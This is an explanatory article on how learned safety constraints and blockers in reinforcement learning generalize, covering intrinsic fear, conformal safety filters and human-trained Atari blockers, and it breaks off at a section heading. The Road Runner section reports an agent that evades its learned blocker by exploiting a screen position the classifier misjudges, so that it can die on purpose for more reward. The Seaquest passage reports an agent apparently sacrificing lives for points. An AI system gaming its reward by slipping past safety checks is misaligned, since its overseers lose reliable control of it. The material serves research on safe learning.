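# How learned prohibitions generalize to neighboring situations in state space

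## States, prohibitions and the two ways a boundary goes wrong

A learned prohibition is a rule that an AI system acquires from data and that marks some situations or actions as off limits. A game-playing program may learn one from its own deaths in the game, a robot from recordings of collisions, and a language model from examples of requests it should refuse. The training data always cover a small part of what the system will later meet, so the rule must also apply to situations outside the data. A rule that extends too far beyond the recorded cases makes the system give up harmless and useful behavior, while one that does not extend far enough leaves it exposed to harms similar to those it has already met.

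Engineers write many prohibitions by hand, such as a cut-off above a fixed temperature. They use learning when nobody can write the rule down. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. That rule is easy to state but very hard to express as a formula.

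### Rewards, costs and budgets

Much of the research on such rules models the problem as a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts on an environment in steps. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The state space is the set of all possible states. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

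The constrained version adds a second number. Each step also incurs a cost, which might be 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and the policy must keep its expected total cost under a budget *d*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

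where π is the policy, *r* the reward, *c* the cost, and γ a discount factor that makes later steps count for less.

The constraint applies to an average, so it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the run, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.01. A policy that falls once in a hundred runs satisfies the constraint. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use this reading in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, where the expected cost equals the probability of failure and the budget caps it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The process may stay within the budget over many episodes and still overheat in any one of them.

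A stricter formulation limits the cost of each step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this is hard to learn and that designers often enforce it from outside the policy. They usually do so with a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and rejects or replaces the ones it rates as unsafe. Robotics papers tend to call this a safety filter. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two formulations by converting the remaining budget and time into a limit for the next action. A shield needs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions in each state, which a budget does not supply.

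### Failure, and the point of no return

The obvious place to draw the boundary is around the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give two examples of such states in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*: a robot vehicle in collision and a bag whose contents have spilled during handling.

Banning only the failure states comes too late. A car one meter from a tree at highway speed has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can prevent the crash. The backward reachable tube includes such cases because it contains the failure set and every state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube assuming the worst disturbance the environment can produce, and counts only failures within a set time horizon. The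 tube depends on the machine as well as the hazard, since a car with weak brakes has more states from which it cannot avoid a crash than a car with good brakes.

An ideal prohibition would cover the tube and nothing else. A boundary is *too wide* where it forbids safe states (false positives, where "positive" means flagged as dangerous) and *too tight* where it permits states inside the tube (false negatives). The same boundary can be too wide in one region and too tight in another.

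### A corridor with lava at the end

An agent walks right along a corridor of 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99, with lava from cell 90 on. It needs two cells to stop, so it stops just short of the lava, on cell 89, if it brakes on 87, but lands in the lava if it brakes on 88. The failure set is cells 90 to 99, and the tube for an agent moving right is cells 88 to 99. The agent has no access to these facts, only a log of safe visits to cells 0 to 60 and of one fall at cell 90, with no record of the approach.

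A forbidden zone that starts anywhere from cell 61 to cell 90 agrees with every entry in the log. That leaves thirty candidates, and only the zone that starts at 88 is right. Here is where some plausible rules put it:

| Assumption | Zone starts at | Safe cells forbidden | Doomed cells permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything unvisited is dangerous | 61 | 27 (cells 61 to 87) | 0 |
| A cell is like the nearest cell in the log | 76 | 12 (cells 76 to 87) | 0 |
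| Stopping takes two cells | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Danger starts where the fall happened | 90 | 0 | 2 (cells 88 and 89) |

All four rules fit the log perfectly, so accuracy on the log cannot rank them. They differ in which states they assume are alike, and the data do not contain that information. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in methods that infer prohibitions from expert behavior. They call it "ill-posed" because different constraints explain the same demonstrations equally well. Forbidding everything the expert never visited always explains the demonstrations, but they dismiss that answer as trivial. One common remedy is to prefer the smallest forbidden set that explains the evidence, which in this corridor forbids only cell 90 and still lets the agent die. Other methods assume that danger changes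 smoothly from one state to the next. Qadri and colleagues prove that even perfect inference from safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set from the tube around it.

Coverage is how much of the state space the data reach. The log covers 62 of the 100 cells. The agent has epistemic uncertainty about cells 61 to 89, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. For example, one careful visit to cell 70 would resolve the uncertainty about that cell. More data would not remove uncertainty that comes from chance. If the floor were slippery and the agent slid an extra cell one time in ten, a longer log would help the agent estimate that rate but not predict the next slide.

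The zones above use only position, but an agent standing still on cell 89 is safe, while one moving right across the same cell is not. A rule that uses only position must treat the two the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this kind of error in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal and a block is placed at random. The shield uses a compressed description of the camera image to accept or refuse each push, and applies the brake when it refuses. The researchers drew 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. One compression, trained only to support prediction and planning, left out the block. The shield built on it refused the push in both scenes of 484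 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made one error in every pair. A compression trained on safety labels alone included the block, and its shield got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs.

They also prove a lower bound on the share of safe actions a shield must refuse if it lets no recorded hazard through. The recorded actions are sorted into groups, and the shield treats every action in a group alike. If a group contains even one hazard, the shield must refuse the whole group, so it refuses at least the safe actions in these mixed groups. With the same number of groups for each compression, those actions made up 96 to 97% of all safe actions for the compression that had lost the block and 44 to 46% for the one trained on safety labels.

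### Moving the threshold

Most learned prohibitions produce a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, and a threshold on that score determines what to refuse. If the shield refuses everything above the threshold, lowering the threshold widens the boundary and raising it tightens the boundary.

The maze experiment puts numbers on the exchange. Mootz and colleagues took 598 hazards that they had kept out of training, ranked them by danger score, and, for a target of 2% missed hazards, set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so that about 2% of hazards fall below it and pass. This procedure, conformal calibration, keeps the average miss rate under the target as long as new hazards come from the same distribution as the old ones. Repeating it for other targets gave the following shares of safe actions refused:

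| Hazards the shield may miss | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused, exact positions as input | 60% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 5% |
| Safe actions refused, compression trained on safety labels | 28% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 4% |

Loosening the threshold reduces needless refusals most at the strict end. In the first row, allowing 2% missed hazards instead of 0.2% cuts needless refusals by 34 percentage points, while going from 2% to 20% cuts them by only another 21. The last few hazards evidently score much like ordinary safe actions, so catching them means refusing many safe actions too. Reducing needless refusals without missing more hazards requires a better-trained score or a better description of the state. Exact positions leave out nothing relevant, so the extra refusals in the first row must come from how well that classifier learned to use them.

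*AnySafe* (2025) uses the same kind of adjustable setting on a robot that sweeps objects. When the calibration was stricter, the shield intervened earlier and kept a larger margin from the failure region.

How much the refusals hurt performance depends on the task. With no shield, the maze planner reached the goal in 72% of the episodes in which the goal was reachable, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall. The shield that had lost the block reduced wall contacts to 1%, but it also reduced the goal rate to 39%. With the shield trained on safety labels, the goal rate stayed at 72% and wall contacts were 6%. Whether this second shield is better depends on how much harm hitting a wall does.

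### The agent's learning moves the test

An agent's own learning changes the kinds of states it meets, so a boundary fitted once may not remain adequate. Suppose the walker in the corridor learns to run and needs six cells to stop when running. The tube for a running agent starts at cell 84. The log contains no running, and the prohibited zone still starts at cell 88, which is exactly right for walking but permits four cells, 84 to 87, from which a running agent cannot stop in time.

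Nakamura and colleagues describe this mismatch in a robot arm that has to lift an open bag without spilling it. The arm has a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the future cost, or the probability of failure, of taking an action in a state. The critic learns from the behavior of a cautious fallback policy, which may never grasp the bag. At deployment, the critic has to rate grasping and dragging with almost no data on either.

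A shield also changes which states the agent visits, because it changes what the agent does. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) trained a safety function on the trajectories of one driving policy in a simulated course with obstacles, then let a shield override that policy. They expected the safety function to make errors in the newly visited states, and it did. Over 1,000 steps, the unshielded car reached 5.9 goals on average and spent 287 steps in states that the safety function rated unsafe. With a fixed threshold, it reached 1.2 goals and still spent 140 steps in such states. With a threshold that tightened whenever recent predictions had been too optimistic, it spent between 20 and 54 steps in such states and reached between 0.8 and 1.3 goals, depending on the setting. The unsafe steps are counted using the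 learned function's own ratings, so they are not a count of collisions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead slow the shift by limiting how far each update may move the policy, so that the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one.

Without outside correction, a boundary that prohibits too much lasts longer than one that prohibits too little, because learners avoid whatever has gone badly and so stop collecting evidence about it. Denrell (2024) analyzes the resulting bias, called the "hot stove effect", in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In one example, payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is not. The expected final average is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average, even though they all observe their payoffs accurately.

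Denrell writes about learning in general, but the same mechanism applies to the corridor. An agent whose prohibited zone starts at 61 stays out of cells 61 to 87, so it never learns that they are safe. An agent whose zone starts at 90 will eventually try to stop from cell 88, fall, and correct the boundary if it survives.

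## Penalizing the steps that lead up to a catastrophe

In Denrell's analysis, a lack of new evidence keeps an avoidance in place, but in a neural-network agent it can erase the avoidance. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes game-playing agents that learn to avoid a fatal mistake, forget what they learned, and keep repeating the mistake for as long as they train. The paper's remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognize the states that lead up to a catastrophe and penalizes the agent for entering them.

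### Why a Q-learner repeats old disasters

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates, for each action available in a state, the total reward that will follow. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate for action *a* in state *s* toward a target *y*, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate for the next state *s′*:

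$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

If there are few enough states, an agent can store its estimates in a table, where the entry for a fatal move won't change until the agent tries that move again. A network uses the same weights to produce every estimate, so an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it become rarer in the training data, and eventually nothing keeps the estimates near the danger from drifting. Training on the agent's entire history only delays this, because the old catastrophes become a negligible share of the data.

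Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right at each step, with random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so climbing earns more, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. A good policy climbs to some point near the edge and then turns back. The DQN finds such a policy quickly, but with further training it collapses into always moving right, falls, recovers and collapses again, and the rate of falls settles at a constant level. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network trained mostly on safe positions is likely to extend that pattern too far.

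Lipton and colleagues tried showing the network its past catastrophes more often, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN.

### The fear radius and the fear factor

Intrinsic fear requires the agent to recognize a catastrophe when one happens, but it doesn't require a description of the danger in advance. After a catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last *k* states of the episode to a danger buffer and all earlier states to a safe buffer, where *k* is called the fear radius. If the episode lasted fewer than *k* steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.

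A classifier called the danger model trains alongside the DQN on batches drawn half from each buffer. Its output *d(s)*, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely state *s* is to lead to a catastrophe within *k* steps. The DQN's target then becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda\, d(s')$$

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. If the next state is the catastrophe itself, the target is just *r* − λ.

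The danger buffer counters the forgetting because old catastrophes stay in it and make up half of every batch, however rarely the agent now dies. The penalty also begins before the catastrophe, while the agent can still avoid it. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent who scolds a child for running with a knife, so that the child learns before anyone gets stabbed.

Drawing each training batch equally from the two buffers also makes the danger model's ratings higher than the recorded frequency of catastrophes. Suppose the danger buffer holds 1,000 states and the safe buffer 100,000, and one state appears 10 times in the first and 1,000 times in the second. That state preceded a catastrophe on about 1% of visits, but because it makes up 1% of each buffer, an ideal classifier trained on balanced batches rates its danger at 50%.

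The radius sets the width of the prohibition. In the corridor with lava from cell 90 on, suppose the agent walks one cell per step and records its approach until it falls at cell 90. Cells 88 and 89 are the two where it can no longer stop in time.

| Fear radius | Cells labeled dangerous before the lava | Safe cells penalized | Doomed cells not penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 88 and 89 | 0 | 0 |
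| 5 | 85 to 89 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 to 89 | 18 | 0 |

The right radius here equals the stopping distance, which the algorithm cannot determine. It counts back along the path the agent took, whereas the backward reachable tube depends on what the agent could have done instead.

The two differ most when the agent performs poorly. In Cart-Pole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Early in training, the agent drops the pole in under 20 steps, so a radius of 20 labels every state it has seen as dangerous, including those where the pole is upright. Lipton and colleagues found that training broke down as a result. They solved this by raising the fear factor gradually from zero, across a million steps in Cart-Pole and 1,000 in Adventure Seeker.

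### Two toy problems and three Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the radius to 5 and the fear factor to 40. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept falling at a constant rate.

A radius of 5 is wider than strictly necessary for this game. Five steps of climbing cover 0.05, so the danger zone is roughly the top twentieth of the hill, and a player there can nearly always escape. Even at position 0.99, a player who turns left falls on the next step only if the noise exceeds two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. But the extra width reduces reward only slightly, since an agent that stays below 0.95 gives up at most about 0.05 per step.

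The method worked less reliably on Cart-Pole. Ordinary DQNs typically dropped the pole or ran off the screen 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a short fear radius, some runs had only a few hundred catastrophes over millions of steps, but others went badly. On the bad runs, the danger model gave a probability above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. On the good runs, it often gave a graded warning, with values between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues then lengthened the radius to 20, partly so that some states would be in both buffers and get intermediate scores.

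In the bad runs, the danger model reproduced its labels almost perfectly, but the boundary it learned was too tight. A penalty confined to states where catastrophe is already unavoidable cannot help the agent choose, because every action there leads to the same outcome. The good runs seem to have succeeded because their classifier was less exact and also marked neighboring states as dangerous.

The experiments on the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly.

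In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, the reward rose but the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found a way to score more points by sacrificing lives. This is possible because the method penalizes danger but leaves the dangerous action available. With these settings, an agent that passes through the whole danger zone loses at most 0.5 at each of about five steps, about 2.5 in total, plus whatever it would have earned with the lost life. If the risky route earns more than that, the agent gets more reward overall by taking it.

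The radius may also have been too short. A diver deep under water could need more than five steps to reach the surface, and the warning about oxygen would then come too late, as the warning in Cart-Pole did. Raising the fear factor would help with the first problem but not with a short radius, so varying the two settings separately would show which was responsible.

### What the penalty can cost

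Theorem 1 limits how much reward intrinsic fear can cost an agent. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that some optimal policy π\* spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. Let π̃ be the best policy once the penalty applies, and let η be a policy's average reward per step, not counting penalties. Then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

With the penalty, π\* loses at most λ on a share ε of its steps, so it still scores at least η(π\*) − λε. Because π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, it scores at least as much. Removing the penalty can only raise π̃'s score, so η(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε.

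The bound on the loss therefore depends on ε, the fraction of time the optimal policy spends in the penalized region. With a fear factor of 0.5 and an ε of 2%, the bound is 0.01 per step, which is negligible when the maximum is 1. If ε is 40%, the bound is 0.2, a fifth of the maximum. Widening the radius adds states to the danger zone, so it can raise ε but never lower it.

With the factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, the bound reaches 1 once ε is 1/40. At that point it allows the agent to lose all of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. The best policy in that game stays near the edge, where the reward is highest, and could easily spend more than 2.5% of its time in the zone. The agents did well anyway, because a detour around the top of the hill gives up little reward. The theorem also limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes.

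Theorem 2 drops the assumption that the danger model is correct. It considers a classifier learned from *N* examples and averages the resulting loss over the states that the learned policy visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's average error over those states is at most

$$3200\,\frac{VC + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where *VC*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the classifier is. The constant makes this a weak bound in practice. With a *VC* of 100 and δ = 0.05, the classifier needs about 330,000 examples before the bound drops below 1. The classifier's error then enters the bound on lost return multiplied by λ/(1 − γ), because mistaken penalties add up over future steps. For that reason the theorem lets the agent plan with a smaller discount factor than the one used to judge it, which shortens its horizon and gives the errors less time to accumulate.

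The guarantee covers only visited states because the examples come from those states. A region that the policy never enters has no weight in the average, so the danger model could rate a cliff there as safe without affecting the bound. This becomes a problem when the policy changes, which is also how the forgetting problem arises. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues account for such changes by adding a term equal to λ/(1 − γ) times the total shift in how often the policy visits each state. With γ = 0.99, returns cannot exceed 100, and a total shift of 0.01 adds 0.5 to the bound if the fear factor λ is 0.5, but 40 if λ is 40.

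Penalizing only the catastrophe would remove the need to choose a radius, but the penalty might then have to be enormous. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, a large enough finite penalty on failure always produces a safe policy. The required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's time horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 5 steps away keeps 59% of its weight, and one 50 steps away keeps about 0.5%. Intrinsic fear shortens the delay before the penalty by penalizing states that come before the catastrophe.

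Some risk limits have no matching penalty at all. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for problems with a cap on the probability of failure, gives an example where penalties below 125 lead the agent to one action and penalties above 125 to another, while the action that is best under the cap never wins. The following payoffs have the same property:

| Option | Reward | Chance of failure | Score with a penalty of 125 |
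|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Middle | 14 | 4% | 9 |
| Bold | 20 | 8% | 10 |

If the cap is 5% and the agent must pick one option outright, the middle one is best. But the bold option is best under a smaller penalty, and the cautious option is best under a larger one.

### Choosing the margin since

Later methods have kept the labeling of steps before a failure more consistently than the penalty. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) cites intrinsic fear as related work but uses a separately trained network to override dangerous actions. Other methods block such actions outright.

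Penalties can make an agent too cautious to complete its task, which is one reason to move away from them. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to cross a small grid-world island without stepping into the water. After early penalties for drowning, the agent gave all states low value estimates and spent its episodes moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers added each cell's distance to the water to the agent's input, it learned to reach the goal. *CSPO* (2026) describes over-caution as a general risk of penalty methods in deep reinforcement learning, since they often need large penalties tuned to the problem.

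Mani and colleagues then had the agent learn the distance. Their model labels each past state with the number of steps remaining before a failure, up to a maximum, and predicts a probability for each number. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input, with no added penalty, and learns how to use it. In a driving simulator, adding the prediction to a standard constrained learner raised its success rate from 9% to 47% and cut the total cost of collisions during training by about a quarter. Raising the maximum beyond about 50 steps brought little further benefit. The method still counts steps along paths taken, so it rates the start of a long track toward a hazard as safe even if the agent cannot turn back.

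*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the original. The agent has to reach a goal in a simulated street scene where some states end the episode without any negative reward. It gets a penalty when its last few observations resemble recorded approaches to such a state, and a threshold sets how close the resemblance must be. The paper reports that a low threshold produced extreme avoidance, while a high one led the agent to take more risks and succeed more. The results support this only weakly. Episodes lasted longest at the middle threshold, and the average reward was 0.001 or less at every setting, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

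The same experiment also tested an older version of the penalty, based on single images, which was active all the time. Each extra step therefore added to the agent's total penalty, and dying early to end the episode became its best option. Average episode length fell from 115 steps with no fear penalty to 61.

The most direct evidence on the width of the margin comes from experiments with a simulated four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026). Ju et al. trained a safety critic to predict whether the robot would fall within the next *H* steps, and a shield used those predictions to correct the robot's actions. They trained the critic on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic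 was harder to train and rated too many unfamiliar states as dangerous. The shield then intervened more often, which reduced the robot's returns and, in some cases, its success rate.

Ju and colleagues also make the edge of the danger zone gradual. A state one step before a fall has almost full weight in training, and the weight drops by 5% with each step further back, to about 0.28 at 25 steps. This builds in the graded warning that emerged in only some of the Cart-Pole runs.

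They compared their critic with a predictor modeled on SafeFall, a method for humanoid robots. The predictor labels only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe, which is a radius of five steps at 50 steps per second.

| | Safety critic, flat ground | SafeFall-style, flat ground | Safety critic, uneven ground | SafeFall-style, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
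| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a fall, in steps | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The wider labels led to earlier warnings and fewer missed falls, but also to more false alarms. The error rates may be unreliable, because the reported accuracy, between 55% and 62%, is lower than those error rates would produce.

These methods also differ in how long they keep old experience. Ju and colleagues, like Lipton and colleagues, store unsafe states in a separate buffer so that the critic does not forget dangers that have become rare. Mani and colleagues discard the oldest experience because the number of steps to failure depends on how the agent behaves, so records from an unskilled early policy give wrong estimates for a skilled one. Keeping old unsafe states could leave the boundary too wide, while discarding old experience could cause the forgetting that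 intrinsic fear was designed to prevent.

A fixed margin may be the wrong thing to look for if the environment changes. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) ties the margin to the current prediction error of the agent's model of its surroundings. The method was tested on a grid representing a frozen lake, where the agent knows the positions of the holes but each move suddenly starts to carry it one tile further. When the agent lands somewhere unexpected, the forbidden zone around every hole widens in proportion to the error. The zone shrinks back to nothing once the agent has updated its model and its predictions are accurate again. This cut safety violations by a factor of about ten compared with a shield alone. However, the margin can react only after a wrong prediction, so it doesn't protect the agent from the first slip after the change.

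## Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Atari games and unseen mazes

Intrinsic fear penalizes an agent for entering danger but doesn't prevent it. A blocker, which is a shield built on a classifier, stops every action it predicts to be catastrophic. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained blockers to imitate a human overseer, hoping that an agent could then learn a game from scratch without a single catastrophe. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained a blocker without human labels and tested it in mazes it had never seen. The learned boundary was too tight in one corner of one game in the first study and probably too wide in the second.

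### Learning to block from a human overseer

In the method of Saunders and colleagues, a human watches the game screen and sees each action the agent proposes. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the human substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. A dataset records each screen, the proposed action and the human's decision. After about 4.5 hours of slowed-down play, the human stops, and a neural network learns to predict from the screen and the action whether the human would have stepped in. This network, which is never turned off, then checks the agent's actions in the human's place for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

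Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which outcomes to count as catastrophes. An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 of them in each game.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Response to a dangerous action | Result with the final blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | No catastrophes |
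| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on level 1 | The agent must choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold on the network's score and raising it until the agent can learn the task. This gives roughly the widest boundary that still leaves the game learnable. Mootz and colleagues derived their threshold from a target miss rate, whereas this method sets it by whether the agent can learn and does not guarantee that the blocker catches every catastrophe.

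In Pong and Space Invaders, the wide boundary did little harm to performance. The guarded agents learned faster and scored better than agents that were penalized for the same catastrophes but not prevented from causing them. The rule in Space Invaders does block one real tactic, shooting a slit through a barrier and firing from behind it, but the agent did not appear to use it.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents that were not used in its training. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker still stopped every attempt. The Pong rule depends almost entirely on the paddle's height, so 120 examples of catastrophes were enough to learn it.

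The agents without a blocker never became fully safe. In Pong and Road Runner, their penalty was larger than anything they could earn in a whole game, yet they kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the guarded Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game:

| | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
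|---|---|---|
| Agent picks actions at random according to its preferences | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always picks its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, so the attempts came mainly from changes in the network. The probability the network gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The blocker has to stay on because of this forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues had described. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a grid with lava, where an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout training.

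### How the Road Runner agent got past its blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. Without oversight, the agent died on level 1 at a rate of 0.005 deaths per frame. With the first blocker, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to the level of the agent without oversight. This blocker let through an average of 0.002 deaths per frame.

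An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment and replaying part of level 1. It earns more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker failed to recognize the danger because the screen looks unusual with the bird in that position.

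The human had labeled the play of a beginner agent, which had no particular reason to visit that corner. As training continued, the agent explored partly at random and occasionally took dangerous actions that the blocker wrongly permitted. Training made these actions rarer if they lowered the reward, so the blocker's errors did little harm in those cases, but it made them more common if they raised the reward. Saunders and colleagues describe this process as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

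A blocker can therefore look accurate in testing and still fail completely. Suppose it misses only the fatal actions in the top right corner, which make up one in a thousand of those a beginner attempts. Tests on the beginner's play would show that it catches 99.9% of fatal actions. Once the agent goes to that corner in every game, the blocker catches none of the fatal actions attempted there.

Saunders and colleagues fixed most of the problem without collecting new data. They spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the network. They did not have to recheck every frame, because they could look for those where the network's prediction differed from the label. The death rate fell from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000.

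The frames were the same both times, so gaps in the data cannot fully explain the first failure. The wrong labels had also distorted the boundary, and with better labels the network apparently detected danger in screens that were not in its training data. It still missed some dangerous screens, and at the improved rate, another 16 million frames would lead to about 1,600 deaths.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labeling as the agent changes. Recent methods update the boundary automatically. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revises its shield continuously as new data arrive. It describes a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the shield blocks some of the actions that would produce data to improve it. *FAITH* (2026) keeps early records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations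 so that its safety model still covers them after the agent's behavior changes. Both methods depend on what the agent has already experienced, so neither would necessarily have recognized the Road Runner trick the first time.

### What the human labor costs

To catch every catastrophe, a blocker needs enough examples of them, and a human has to watch the agent until they turn up. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

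$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a human needs to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs for training. In Pong, labeling took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples:

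$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The total was this low only because the agent was early in training and often entered the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at that stage would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock. A blocker therefore takes the most human time to train when the agent already causes catastrophes only occasionally.

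Dangers that appear late in a game also increase the time a human must spend overseeing the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms to explore, agents from 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge they could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would need at least a year to oversee that much play.

Blocking can also keep examples out of the blocker's training data. In Space Invaders the player starts on the left. After the human had stopped it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it could fire without a penalty. For many games it never went under the other two barriers, so the human had nothing to label there. This is an example of Denrell's hot stove effect. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for the missing examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by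 starting some games with the player in the center or on the right.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a similar trick in simulated control tasks, starting some runs close to the obstacle. They also withheld the penalty for catastrophes during the labeling phase so the agent would not learn to avoid them too soon. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and the whole phase lasted three to five hours, depending on the task. But starting next to a danger requires knowing where it is, which is harder when the dangers are varied or unknown.

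Saunders and colleagues also propose calling the human only when the agent approaches unfamiliar states. That would save a lot of time, but the rule must trigger a call for every new kind of danger.

### Unseen grids with lava

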